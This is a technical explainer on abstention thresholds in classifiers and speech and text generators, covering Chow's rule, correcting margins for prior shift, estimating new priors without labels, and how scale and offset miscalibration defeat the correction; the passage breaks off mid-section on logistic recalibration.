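# Abstention thresholds on new data: prior shift and miscalibrated margins as explanations of failure

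## What an abstention threshold is and what it assumes

An abstention threshold is a cut-off on a score, beyond which a classifier or text generator declines to answer. It can fail even when the score is informative. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, has a reserved symbol that ends the transcript, and if it chooses that symbol first, the transcript is empty. In *The Null Token Knows*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found that this symbol scores higher on recordings without speech than on recordings with speech. But even on recordings without speech, some ordinary word often scores higher than the symbol, so Whisper writes text anyway.

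### The basic terms, on one example

Suppose a recogniser receives 1,000 clips and should abstain on the 200 that contain no speech. The prior π, the share of clips that call for abstention, is then 0.2. Much of what follows is easier on the log-odds (or logit) scale, which converts a probability p to the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so that even odds become zero. The log-odds of the prior are log(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39.

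Now take a clip with a steady hum. If a hum like this occurs in 30% of the empty clips and 3% of the clips with speech, it is ten times as probable among the empty ones. That factor of ten is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is about 2.30. Bayes' rule on the log-odds scale is plain addition:

log-odds that the clip is empty = log-odds of the prior + log likelihood ratio = −1.386 + 2.303 ≈ 0.92

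This corresponds to a probability of 0.71. Counting the clips gives the same answer. The hum occurs in 60 of the 200 empty clips and 24 of the 800 others, so 60 of the 84 clips with the hum are empty, and 60/84 is 0.71.

A neural network produces a score for each possible output rather than carrying out this sum explicitly. The abstain margin is the score for abstaining minus the best score for answering. If "write nothing" scores 4.1 and the best word scores 5.0, the margin is −0.9. The system abstains when the margin is above the threshold. The threshold is normally zero because that means picking the output with the highest score. A margin is calibrated when it equals the true log-odds that the input calls for abstention. If the margin is calibrated, about 71 in 100 clips with a margin of 0.92 will be empty.

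The system makes a missed abstention when it answers an input it should have abstained on, and a false abstention when it abstains on an input it should have answered. If the recogniser writes text for 30 of the 200 empty clips and returns nothing for 40 of the 800 clips with speech, its missed-abstention rate is 15% and its false-abstention rate is 5%. These two rates together are its operating point. Coverage, the share of inputs that the system answers, is 79%, since it answers 30 empty clips and 760 with speech. Raising the threshold makes the system abstain less often, so false abstentions fall and missed abstentions rise.

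*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) evaluates an operating point by its expected cost, the sum of the error rates, each weighted by the cost of the error and the share of inputs to which the rate applies. If both errors cost 1, the recogniser's expected cost is 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.07. The best policy that ignores the input is never to abstain, which has an expected cost of 0.2, so a system with a higher expected cost is worse than never abstaining.

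The same accounting gives the right threshold. Let a missed abstention cost m, let a false one cost f, and let q be the probability that the input calls for abstention. Answering costs qm on average and abstaining costs (1−q)f, so abstaining is cheaper when

q > f/(f + m), or equivalently log(q/(1−q)) > log(f/m).

If losing real speech and inventing speech are equally bad, the threshold is zero on the log-odds scale. If losing real speech is four times as bad, the threshold rises to log 4, about 1.39, and the system should stay silent only when the clip is at least 80% likely to be empty. When the margin is calibrated, the relative harm of the two errors determines the threshold, so there is no need to search for one. Ferrer notes that for any other margin, the formula's threshold is suboptimal and has to be tuned on data.

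### Chow's rule

The theory is older than neural speech recognition. In 1957 C. K. Chow described an optimum character recogniser with one channel for each character, a "rejection channel", and a network that compared the channels. His 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The optimum rule is now called Chow's rule.

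The derivation takes three lines. A correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the most probable class has probability p, naming it costs 1 − p on average, and naming any other class costs at least as much. Abstaining costs d whatever the input is. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − p > d, which is to say

abstain when the highest class probability is below 1 − d.

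With d = 0.2, the system answers only when its highest class probability is above 0.8. With two classes, that probability is always at least 0.5, so the rule never abstains once the penalty for abstaining reaches half the penalty for an error.

Chow's rule is a special case of choosing the action with the lowest expected loss. The actions need not match the classes. In Ferrer's example, a patient either has a tumour or does not, but the doctor reading the brain scan can operate, send the patient home or order more tests. The penalty for abstaining can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input.

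Probability estimates can be badly off without doing harm, provided that they fall on the correct side of the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore too strict when it objects that the rule is optimal only with exact knowledge of the probabilities, which is impossible in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a system with two classes and d = 0.2 needs to establish only whether the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, below 0.2 or in between. Whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision. But an estimate that is good enough for one threshold may not be good enough for another. If d falls to 0.1, the threshold moves to 0.9, and a system that reports a true 0.88 as 0.96 will make a prediction when it should abstain.

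### The matching rule for a text generator

For language models the usual formulation rewards abstention instead of pricing it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, propose a score of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, with the value of t written into the prompt. An answer that is correct with probability p earns p on average, and abstaining earns t for certain. So the system should

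answer only when the probability of being correct exceeds t.

This is Chow's rule again. The score is 1 minus the cost, so t = 1 − d.

Exam-style scoring can set the same threshold. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points, a threshold of t corresponds to L = t/(1−t), which is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. More generally, if a correct answer gains g points and a wrong one loses l, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p > l/(g + l). *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026), an evaluation of memory in vision-language models, uses two such payoffs in its prompts, +1 and −4, which give a threshold of 80%, and +3 and −1, which give 25%.

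*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) states that a policy beats abstaining on every item exactly when its accuracy on the items it attempts exceeds the threshold t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) gives the size of the gain as coverage × (accuracy on answered items − t). With t = 0.75, a model that answers 60% of questions at 70% accuracy scores 0.03 lower than one that never answers.

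Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on short factual questions. The models abstained more as the threshold t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9 every one of them scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. Moon found the same at t = 0.75 for 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A poor score alone is not enough to identify the cause. When Moon forced these checkpoints to answer, they were right on only 35 to 61% of the questions, so ignorance and bad decisions about when to abstain could each account for much of the loss.

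Moon therefore tested whether the stated threshold had any effect. To follow it, a model must be allowed to abstain, must compare t with a probability of being correct, and must have a usable estimate of that probability. At t = 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, so the wording of the prompt affected abstention far more than the threshold did. This result may not hold for other models, because these were small models from four related training recipes, and the larger models in Kalai and colleagues' work did respond to t. Even so, a high abstention rate is not enough to show that a model is following the threshold. An engineer can avoid this problem by applying the threshold outside the model, to a score that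 the model produces. Coverage then cannot rise with t, but the score may still not be a usable estimate of the probability of being correct.

### Two designs of abstention

So far "calls for abstention" has had two meanings, and they correspond to two ways of building a system.

In one design, abstention is an output with its own score, which competes with the scores of the answers. Chow's rejection channel is an early case. Some modern classifiers have an extra reject class, and a text generator can use its null token, the reserved symbol for ending the output or emitting nothing. Borodin and colleagues use the margin between the scores of that symbol and the best word, with zero as the boundary. In this design, whether an input calls for abstention depends only on the input. A silent recording, for example, has no correct transcript, however good the recogniser is. The prior π is the share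 of inputs that call for abstention, so it is a property of the data alone.

The other design leaves the answering system unchanged and puts a threshold on confidence in its answer. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) describes this design as a classifier paired with a selector, which accepts the classifier's answer when a confidence score exceeds a cut-off. The score may be the highest class probability or a measure of how close the input lies to training examples that the classifier got right. The inputs that call for abstention are those the system would get wrong. The system's error rate, one minus its accuracy, replaces π, and the likelihood ratio compares inputs the system answers wrongly with inputs it answers correctly.

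The cost formula used for the recogniser also applies here. Under the scoring of Kalai and colleagues, a wrong answer loses t and a needless abstention loses 1 − t, so the formula gives a rule of abstaining when the probability of being wrong exceeds 1 − t. At t = 0.75, the threshold on the log-odds that the answer is wrong is log(1/3), or −1.10.

Moon's questions show how much the two base rates can differ. All of the questions had answers, so the share of inputs that deserved no answer was zero. The share that the model would get wrong ranged from 39% to 65% across checkpoints, a spread of about 1.07 in log-odds with no change in the data. Replacing a model with a better one leaves π unchanged in the first design but shifts the base rate in the second.

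In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish whether anyone could answer a query from how confident the model is in its response. They add a third ground for refusal, conflict with human values. Thresholds on confidence are common, they report, but confidence is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable. A deployed assistant meets both problems, since it may be asked about a birthday that no source records or about one that it has merely failed to learn.

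### Ranking the inputs and choosing the threshold

Whether a score ranks inputs correctly is a separate question from where to set the threshold. An example with four invented clips shows the difference.

| Clip | Calls for abstention? | Abstain margin | Output at threshold 0 | Output at threshold −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Yes | −1 | Text | Nothing |
| Fan noise | Yes | −2 | Text | Nothing |
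| Mumbled speech | No | −5 | Text | Text |
| Clear speech | No | −8 | Text | Text |

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen input that calls for abstention has a higher margin than a randomly chosen input that does not. The table contains four such pairs, all in the right order, so the AUROC is 1.0, the best possible value. But at the usual threshold of zero, the system writes text for every clip, so its missed-abstention rate is 100%.

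Moving the threshold to −3 corrects all the errors, and so does adding 3 to the score for abstaining. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant does not help, because a negative margin stays negative. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method, divides all scores by the same positive number, so it cannot change which output has the highest score, as Borodin and colleagues point out.

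AUROC is the same for all these variants because it depends only on the order of the scores, which they all preserve. Ferrer concludes that anyone who reports only AUROC is assuming that someone will be able to choose the threshold optimally later.

Calibration does not guarantee good ranking, either. A recogniser that returns a margin of −1.39 for each of the 1,000 clips in the earlier example is perfectly calibrated, since 20% of them are empty, as that margin implies. But it is useless for ranking them, with an AUROC of 0.5, the value for random order.

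The −3 in the table is easy to find with labelled data, but the next dataset is harder. Ferrer describes a developer who picks the threshold at which a system catches 95% of the cases of interest in the development data. On new data, the same threshold will most likely catch a different share. One possible reason is prior shift, in which the share of empty clips changes while the clips of each kind stay the same. The humming clip's log-odds of 0.92 included −1.39 for the share of empty clips, so the 0.92 would be wrong after such a shift, even though the hum would be as informative as before.

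## How a change in the share of inputs that call for abstention moves the right threshold

Suppose the recogniser moves to a site where 5% of the clips are empty instead of 20%. The hum still occurs in 30% of the empty clips and 3% of the clips with speech. Of 2,000 clips, 100 are empty and 30 of those contain the hum, as do 57 of the 1,900 clips with speech. So 30 of the 87 clips with the hum are empty, or 34%, down from 71% at the old site. The recogniser should therefore transcribe clips with the hum at the new site, although it was right to return nothing for them at the old one.

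### The correction

Write A for "the input calls for abstention" and x for the input. Bayes' rule gives

P(A | x) = π p(x | A) / p(x)

P(not A | x) = (1 − π) p(x | not A) / p(x)

Dividing the first line by the second removes p(x), and taking logarithms gives the sum already used for the hum:

log-odds given the input = log likelihood ratio + logit(π).

The log likelihood ratio depends only on what the inputs within each class look like. The prior comes in as a constant, the same for every input. If the prior changes and nothing else does, the new log-odds differ from the old by the difference between two constants:

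corrected margin = margin + logit(π_test) − logit(π_train).

Here π_train is the prior in the training data and π_test is the prior in the new data. For the hum, this gives log-odds of 0.916 − 2.944 + 1.386 = −0.642, or a probability of 34%, which agrees with the count.

An engineer can also leave the margin uncorrected and raise the threshold by the same 1.56. When the two errors have different losses, the threshold for the uncorrected margin is log(f/m) + logit(π_train) − logit(π_test). *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) gives the same rule without logarithms, as a threshold on the likelihood ratio equal to the ratio of the losses times the ratio of the class shares.

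*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) already described the formula as well known. Its version, which works for any number of classes, multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of the class's new share to its old share, then rescales the results to sum to one. With two classes, this is the same as adding a constant to the log-odds.

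### The two premises

The first premise is that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, consider this reasonable where the class causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common but need not change how it looks on an X-ray. Saerens and colleagues add that whoever assembled the training set must have chosen examples by class, not by content. An engineer who adds silent clips to the training data meets this condition by drawing them at random from all silent clips, but not by picking the cleanest ones.

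The prior can change without this premise being true. Suppose a question-answering system begins to receive more questions about obscure people. The share of questions it should decline goes up, but the probability that any particular question calls for abstention may stay the same. If so, this is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but P(A | x) does not. The old margin is still right, and adding the correction would make it wrong.

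The second premise is that the margin is calibrated on the training data. The margin equals the log likelihood ratio plus logit(π_train) only if this holds, and the correction then needs to replace only logit(π_train) with its value for the new data. A margin on another scale may rank inputs just as well, but the correction will shift it by the wrong amount. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) similarly notes that class probabilities can be miscalibrated even without shift, so correcting only their bias is not enough.

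### What prior shift leaves alone and what it changes

If the threshold stays fixed and only π changes, the missed-abstention rate does not change, because it depends on what the inputs that call for abstention look like, not on how many there are. The false-abstention rate in the other class stays the same for the same reason. Lipton and colleagues prove this for any fixed classifier. Its output depends on the class only through the input, so if the inputs within a class keep their distribution, the outputs do too. AUROC also stays the same, because it compares one input from each class.

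When the share of inputs that call for abstention changes, any quantity that pools the two classes can change, including how often the system abstains, the proportion of its abstentions that are warranted, and the expected cost. The threshold with the lowest expected cost also changes. The overall error rate always lies between the missed-abstention and false-abstention rates. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) uses the many-class version of this bound, which is that accuracy cannot fall below the classifier's accuracy on its worst class, whatever the class mix.

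A prior shift is less likely to break error limits set for each class than a limit on the overall error. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study classifiers that abstain as rarely as possible while keeping the error rate in each of two classes below its own limit. Neither limit depends on the class shares, so a fixed rule that meets both will still meet them after a prior shift, although it may abstain more or less often.

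### From 50% to 5%

Suppose the log likelihood ratio is normally distributed with variance 4 in both classes, with mean +2 for inputs that call for abstention and −2 for the others. (When the log likelihood ratio is normal, the means must be plus and minus half the variance.) In the training data, the share of inputs that call for abstention, π, is 50%, so logit(π) is zero and the calibrated margin equals the log likelihood ratio. Both kinds of error are equally bad, so the right threshold is zero. In deployment π falls to 5%, and the right threshold on the old margin rises from zero to 2.94.

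| | Training, π = 50%, threshold 0 | Deployment, π = 5%, threshold 0 | Deployment, π = 5%, threshold 2.94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed-abstention rate | 15.9% | 15.9% | 68.2% |
| False-abstention rate | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.7% |
| Share of inputs abstained on | 50.0% | 19.3% | 2.2% |
| Abstentions that are warranted | 84.1% | 21.8% | 71% |
| Errors, as a share of all inputs | 15.9% | 15.9% | 4.0% |
| Errors if the system never abstained | 50.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

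The standard deviation is 2, so a threshold of zero is one standard deviation from each class's mean and puts 15.9% of each class on the wrong side. That is true at any π, and because the two rates are equal here, the overall error rate doesn't change with π either. But in deployment the system makes about three times as many errors as one that never abstains. Of 10,000 inputs, 500 call for abstention, and the old threshold catches 421 of them but also abstains on 1,507 of the 9,500 inputs it should have answered.

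The corrected threshold cuts false abstentions from 1,507 to 64. However, the system now catches only 159 of the 500 inputs that call for abstention, so the missed-abstention rate rises from 16% to 68%. The change is still worthwhile given how the example weighs the two kinds of error, though it might look like a fault to someone monitoring only missed abstentions. When few inputs call for abstention, only strong evidence justifies abstaining, and this score seldom provides it. Even the best threshold beats never abstaining by only one percentage point.

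If missing 68% of the cases is unacceptable, then the two errors are not equally harmful. Suppose a missed abstention does 19 times as much harm as a false one. The cost term is then log(1/19), or −2.94, which cancels the correction for the prior, so the old threshold of zero is still right. A low prior therefore doesn't justify raising a threshold unless someone has also stated the relative harm of the two errors.

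### Estimating the new prior without labels

The correction requires π_test, but new data usually arrive without labels. If the total number of inputs that call for abstention is known, one can search for a constant that, when added to every input's log-odds, makes the probabilities sum to that total. Election analysts do this when they have a probability for each voter and then learn the vote count. *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates* (Rosenman and Olivella, 2021) describes this method, called the "logit shift".

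Without a total, the prior has to be estimated from the scores. Suppose a recogniser was trained on data in which half the clips were empty. For simplicity, it outputs only two probabilities that a clip is empty, 0.8 and 0.2, and it abstains at 0.8. It is calibrated, and on labelled data from the old site it abstains on 80% of the empty clips and 20% of those with speech. At the new site, it outputs 0.8 for 230 of 1,000 clips and 0.2 for the other 770.

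Saerens and colleagues estimate the prior by expectation-maximisation, a general procedure that alternates between inferring hidden labels and re-estimating the quantities that depend on them. It starts from the training prior as a first guess and repeats two steps:

1. Correct each clip's probability from the training prior to the current guess.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all the clips and take that average as the next guess.

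In the first round the guess is 50%, the same as the training prior, so the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Their average is (230 × 0.8 + 770 × 0.2)/1,000, or 33.8%. In the second round, correcting from 50% to 33.8% turns 0.8 into 0.671 and 0.2 into 0.113. The new average is (230 × 0.671 + 770 × 0.113)/1,000, or 24.2%. The guess keeps falling until it settles at 5%, where the two probabilities are 0.174 and 0.013 and their average is again 5%. This prior maximizes the likelihood of the scores on the new data.

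The estimate approaches 5% slowly because this score separates the classes poorly. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five rounds in their main simulation.

The confusion-matrix method goes straight to the answer. A confusion matrix records how often a classifier makes each decision for each true class. Under prior shift those rates carry over to the new site, so the share of clips on which the recogniser abstains must satisfy

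0.23 = 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π),

which gives π = (0.23 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 5%. For many classes, the same reasoning produces a system of linear equations. The method was already standard in 2002, when Saerens and colleagues used it as their baseline. Lipton and colleagues developed it for modern classifiers, estimating the ratio of each class's new share to its old one, and proved that the estimate converges to the truth as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow.

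This method of estimating π needs only the classifier's decisions, so it works even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated, as long as its decisions differ enough between classes. The two-class formula divides by the difference between the two abstention rates. If that difference is small, the method magnifies small errors in the observed share, and if it is zero, the method gives no estimate. Even with a good estimate of π, correcting an uncalibrated margin is not safe. Lipton and colleagues avoid that problem by retraining the classifier with examples weighted by the estimated ratios.

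Sampling noise matters more when the new prior is low. In a batch of 1,000 clips, it moves the 23% by about 1.3 percentage points, which moves the estimated prior by about 2.2 points. With only 100 clips, the recogniser will abstain on fewer than 20 about one time in five, and the formula then returns a negative prior. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) reports that such impossible values are common in practice. In one of its examples, with the same confusion matrix, the classifier assigns every input to one class and the estimated shares are 4/3 and −1/3. The paper's remedy is to choose, among valid priors only, the one that makes the observed decisions most likely. With two classes, this means replacing a negative estimate with zero. A zero is still awkward for abstention because its log-odds are minus infinity, so the corrected system would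 never abstain.

A rough estimate of the prior can recover much of the accuracy lost when the class mix changes. Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on balanced data and tested them on sets with other class mixes. On artificial data with a true prior of 10%, the average estimate was 14.7% with expectation-maximisation and 18.1% with the confusion matrix. Correcting the outputs with these estimates raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% and 93.1% respectively, compared with 94.0% using the true prior. On a diabetes dataset with a true prior of 20%, the two methods gave estimates of 24.8% and 31.3%, and accuracy rose from 67.4% to 76.3% and 74.4%.

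They also proposed a test of whether the prior has changed, which compares the likelihood of the new data under the old and the estimated priors. In the simulation, it detected every real change in all ten runs and found none when the prior was still 50%. However, the test assumes the first premise, so it can reject the old prior in favour of a new one but does not check whether the inputs themselves have changed.

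Later comparisons do not settle which estimator is better. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which expectation-maximisation beat the confusion-matrix methods, provided that calibration corrected a separate offset for each class. Sipka and colleagues found that their repaired confusion-matrix method did better than expectation-maximisation with this calibration in most cases.

### What the work of 2026 changes

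Expectation-maximisation averages probabilities, so all of them have to be right. Zhang and colleagues try to relax this requirement. Their method first treats the classifier's most confident predictions as true labels and counts the classes among them. It then works through the remaining inputs from most to least confident, correcting each prediction for the current class counts and adding the most probable class to the tally. After a final pass over all the inputs, it uses each class's share of the predictions as the estimate. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images, it consistently beat expectation-maximisation.

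Estimating the prior by counting predictions may work less well for abstention. Zhang and colleagues assume an accurate classifier, for which counting predictions is nearly the same as counting true labels. In the 50%-to-5% example, the classes overlap, and even with the correct prior the system abstains on only 2.2% of inputs when 5% call for it. Counting its decisions would therefore give an estimate less than half the true prior.

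Alsulaimawi deals with a prior that keeps changing while the system is in use. The method updates its estimate of the prior from confident predictions as inputs arrive, and moves the threshold accordingly. If the prior varies smoothly and few inputs lie close to the decision boundary, the total extra loss over T inputs, compared with knowing the prior exactly, grows no faster than √(T log T), so the average extra loss per input shrinks towards zero. The method is somewhat circular because the predictions used to estimate the prior come from the same classifier whose threshold that estimate sets.

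Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, examine recentring, which moves the threshold to the mean margin on the new, unlabelled data. They prove that for two normal classes with equal variance, recentring under pure prior shift is always worse than leaving the threshold unchanged, even with unlimited data. When inputs that call for abstention become rare, the right threshold rises, but recentring lowers the threshold because the mean margin falls.

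The 50%-to-5% example fits their model and shows how much the error rate can rise. If the threshold is set at the mean margin in deployment, −1.8, the system errs on 44% of inputs, compared with 15.9% at the old threshold and 4.0% at the right one.

The same mean margin can have another cause. Suppose half the inputs still call for abstention, but something about the new site lowers every margin by 1.8. Recentring is now exactly right and brings the error back to 15.9%, from 24% at the old threshold. Correcting for prior shift instead raises the error to 37%, because the system abstains on only 28% of inputs and the confusion-matrix method therefore estimates a prior of 18%, not the true 50%, and sets the threshold too high.

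Jhawar and Wang conclude that no procedure that uses only the mean can choose correctly in both situations. They add that richer statistics may distinguish the two. In this example the variance would, since it is about 4.8 after the prior shift and 8 after the change in the inputs. But using the variance this way requires knowing that both classes are normal and what their variances are, and a developer with real data seldom knows this.

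### Abstention adapted to label shift

Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) built the correction into a complete abstention system in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*. The system follows the second design, so it abstains on some of its own predictions. The shifting prior is the mix of the classes it predicts, such as positive and negative film reviews.

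This difference affects what to correct. If negative reviews become more common, the classifier's errors will include more of them. The inputs it gets wrong will then differ from those it got wrong before, which violates the first premise for adding a constant to a confidence score. Shrikumar and colleagues instead correct the class probabilities and derive the abstentions from them. They calibrate the classifier on held-out data and adjust its probabilities to the new mix by expectation-maximisation. They then use these probabilities in place of the missing labels to estimate how much abstaining on a given set of inputs would improve a chosen performance measure. The system abstains on the set with the largest estimated gain, up to a fixed budget.

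For comparison, they used an older method by Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, which searches the validation data for the best cut-off for each predicted class. The validation data had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, while the test data had twice as many negatives as positives. The table gives the share of positive reviews that the system detected while correctly classifying 99% of the negative ones. Without abstention, this share was 35.7%.

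| How the system chose its abstentions | Abstaining on 15% | Abstaining on 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Largest estimated gain, old class mix | 49.6% | 62.3% |
| Largest estimated gain, corrected mix | 52.4% | 70.7% |
| Searched cut-offs, old class mix | 44.1% | 69.8% |
| Searched cut-offs, corrected mix | 49.3% | 58.7% |

The correction helped the first method at both budgets. With searched cut-offs, it helped at 15% but hurt at 30%, and the pattern was the same on photographs of cats and dogs. At the larger budget, the uncorrected search did about as well as the corrected version of the new method. These results come from 2018 classifiers under a mild shift (0.69 in log-odds, against 2.94 in the earlier example), so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about how much a current system would gain.

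The cost formula q > f/(f + m) contains no prior, so it remains right for any class mix as long as q is the corrected probability. A searched cut-off, however, depends on the validation mix, because the search returns whatever value gave the best result on that dataset. For a measure such as detection at 99% specificity, the best inputs to abstain on depend on how all the scores are distributed, and that changes with the mix. Correcting the probabilities changes the scores but not the searched cut-offs, so whether the cut-offs still suit the scores is partly luck. To adapt such a system, a developer would have to repeat the search on data with the new mix, or on validation data reweighted to resemble it.

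## How a margin on the wrong scale defeats the correction

The correction for a new prior assumes a calibrated margin, and many neural networks do not produce one. A straight line describes the simplest errors:

margin = a × (true log-odds) + c.

The scale a stretches or compresses the margin, and the offset c moves it up or down. A calibrated margin has a = 1 and c = 0. The humming clip's true log-odds were 0.92, so with a = 2 its margin is 1.83. Reading that margin as log-odds gives a probability of 86%, when the true probability is 71%.

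### The right correction

Write Δ for the change in the log-odds of the prior, logit(π_test) − logit(π_train). After a prior shift, the true log-odds of every input change by Δ, so the margin should become

a × (true log-odds + Δ) + c = old margin + aΔ.

The right amount to add is therefore a times the change in log-odds. The textbook correction adds the change itself, which is right only when a = 1. An engineer who prefers to leave the margin alone should abstain when it exceeds

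a × (log(f/m) − Δ) + c,

where f and m are again the costs of a false and a missed abstention.

This formula also shows why a scale error can go unnoticed. Suppose c is zero, the two errors are equally bad and the prior has not changed. The term in brackets is then zero, so the best threshold is zero for any value of a. The system therefore makes the same decisions as a calibrated one.

The error appears once the costs or the prior change. In the earlier case, a false abstention is four times as harmful as a missed one, so the right cut-off is a probability of 80%. If a = 2, a threshold of log 4 on the margin corresponds to true odds of only 2 to 1, and the system abstains at probabilities of 67% and above. If a = 0.5, the same threshold corresponds to odds of 16 to 1, and the system abstains only at 94% and above.

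### From 50% to 5% with the wrong scale

In the example where π falls from 50% to 5%, Δ is −2.94. If the margin has a = 2 and c = 0, a threshold of zero still gives the best possible error rate on the training data, 15.9%, so nothing looks wrong. In deployment the right amount to add is −5.89, but the textbook correction adds only half of that. If a is 0.5 instead, the right amount is −1.47, and the textbook correction adds twice as much.

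| Deployment, π = 5% | Right correction, any a | Textbook correction, a = 2 | Textbook correction, a = 0.5 | Never abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System abstains when the true probability exceeds | 50% | 19% | 95% | – |
| Missed-abstention rate | 68.2% | 39.6% | 97.4% | 100% |
| False-abstention rate | 0.7% | 4.1% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| Errors, as a share of all inputs | 4.0% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

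With a = 2, the textbook correction is too small. The system gets about 590 of 10,000 inputs wrong, far fewer than the 1,590 or so it would get wrong without the correction, but more than the 500 that a system that never abstains would get wrong. With a = 0.5, the correction is too large, and the system catches only 13 of the 500 inputs that call for abstention. Its error rate is barely below that of never abstaining. This second failure is harder to notice, because it seems reasonable for a system to almost never abstain when abstention is rarely needed.

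### An offset without a scale error

An offset, by contrast, raises the error rate even on the training data. With a = 1 and c = 1, every margin is too high by one, as it would be in a calibrated system that expected 73% of inputs to call for abstention instead of 50%. At a threshold of zero, the system abstains too often, and its error rate on the training data is 18.8% instead of 15.9%. Anyone who checks the threshold on labelled data will find that 1 works better than 0.

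Because a is 1 here, the textbook correction adds the right amount, but it leaves the offset c in place. The error rate in deployment is 4.8% with the offset and 4.0% without it. The offset needs to be subtracted only once, even if the prior changes again.

Searching for the best threshold on one labelled dataset therefore finds the offset but not the scale. If the costs are equal, the search returns c, whatever a is. A developer can tune the threshold to the lowest error rate the score allows and still not know how far to move it when the prior changes.

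### Where scale and offset errors come from

Overfitting is the classical explanation for margins that are too large. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that if a classifier gets every example in a labelled set right, multiplying all its scores by a larger number always lowers its loss on that set. The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. So once a large network fits all its training examples, further training can keep lowering the loss by inflating the scores, without improving any decision. They caution that overfitting does not fully explain large margins, since theoretical results on logistic regression with many parameters show that calibration does not simply get worse as the model grows. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that model capacity, normalization and regularization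 all strongly affected calibration, and that calibration got worse even as classification error fell.

Training on human preferences or other rewards can sharpen probabilities for another reason. Suppose a system earns a reward for choosing correctly between a transcript and silence, and a clip is 71% likely to be empty. The system minimizes its expected cross-entropy by giving silence a probability of 71%, but maximizes its expected reward by giving silence 100%. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original model, which limits the sharpening but isn't designed to calibrate the probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro report that language models are somewhat well calibrated after pretraining, and that both reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning put that calibration at risk.

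Losses that weight some examples more than others can produce either error. Ferrer notes that if the loss weights whole classes, the weights determine the prior built into the probabilities. Giving each abstention example ten times the weight multiplies the odds by ten, so c is log 10, or 2.30, if π_train is still taken from the raw counts. Focal loss, which Sipka and colleagues mention as a method for datasets with rare classes, weights individual examples instead. In a common form, it multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the true class, so examples that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence add little to the loss. For an input with a true probability of 80%, the average focal loss is lowest at a reported probability of about 63%. That shrinks the log-odds from 1.39 to 0.52, a scale of roughly 0.4.

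A text generator has a further source of offset even if all its probabilities are right, because its abstain margin compares the null token only with the most likely word. Suppose it gives the null token 40% and each of six words 10%. The true log-odds of abstaining against answering are log(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, but the margin is log(0.4/0.1), or 1.39. The difference is log 6, and it varies from input to input with the number of competing words, so no single constant removes it exactly.

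### What each repair removes

The usual repairs all fit a small function on labelled data that the network did not train on, but they differ in what that function can do.

Temperature scaling divides the scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen to minimize cross-entropy. If c is zero, the right temperature is a. As the four-clip example showed, temperature scaling never changes which output scores highest. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only repair linear in the scores with this property. Any linear repair that could correct an offset must therefore be able to change which output scores highest.

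Temperature scaling can make the correction for a new prior work, but only if it is applied first. With a = 2, halving the margin and then adding −2.94 gives the 4.0% error rate. If −2.94 is added first, halving the result doesn't change its sign, so the error rate stays at 5.9%.

Temperature scaling can fail when there are few labelled examples. If the classifier happens to make no mistakes on them, the best temperature is zero and every probability becomes 0 or 1. Mattei and Loureiro describe one remedy, which is to forbid any temperature that makes the classifier more confident.

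Logistic recalibration regresses the true labels on the margin:

log-odds that the input calls for abstention = slope × margin + intercept.

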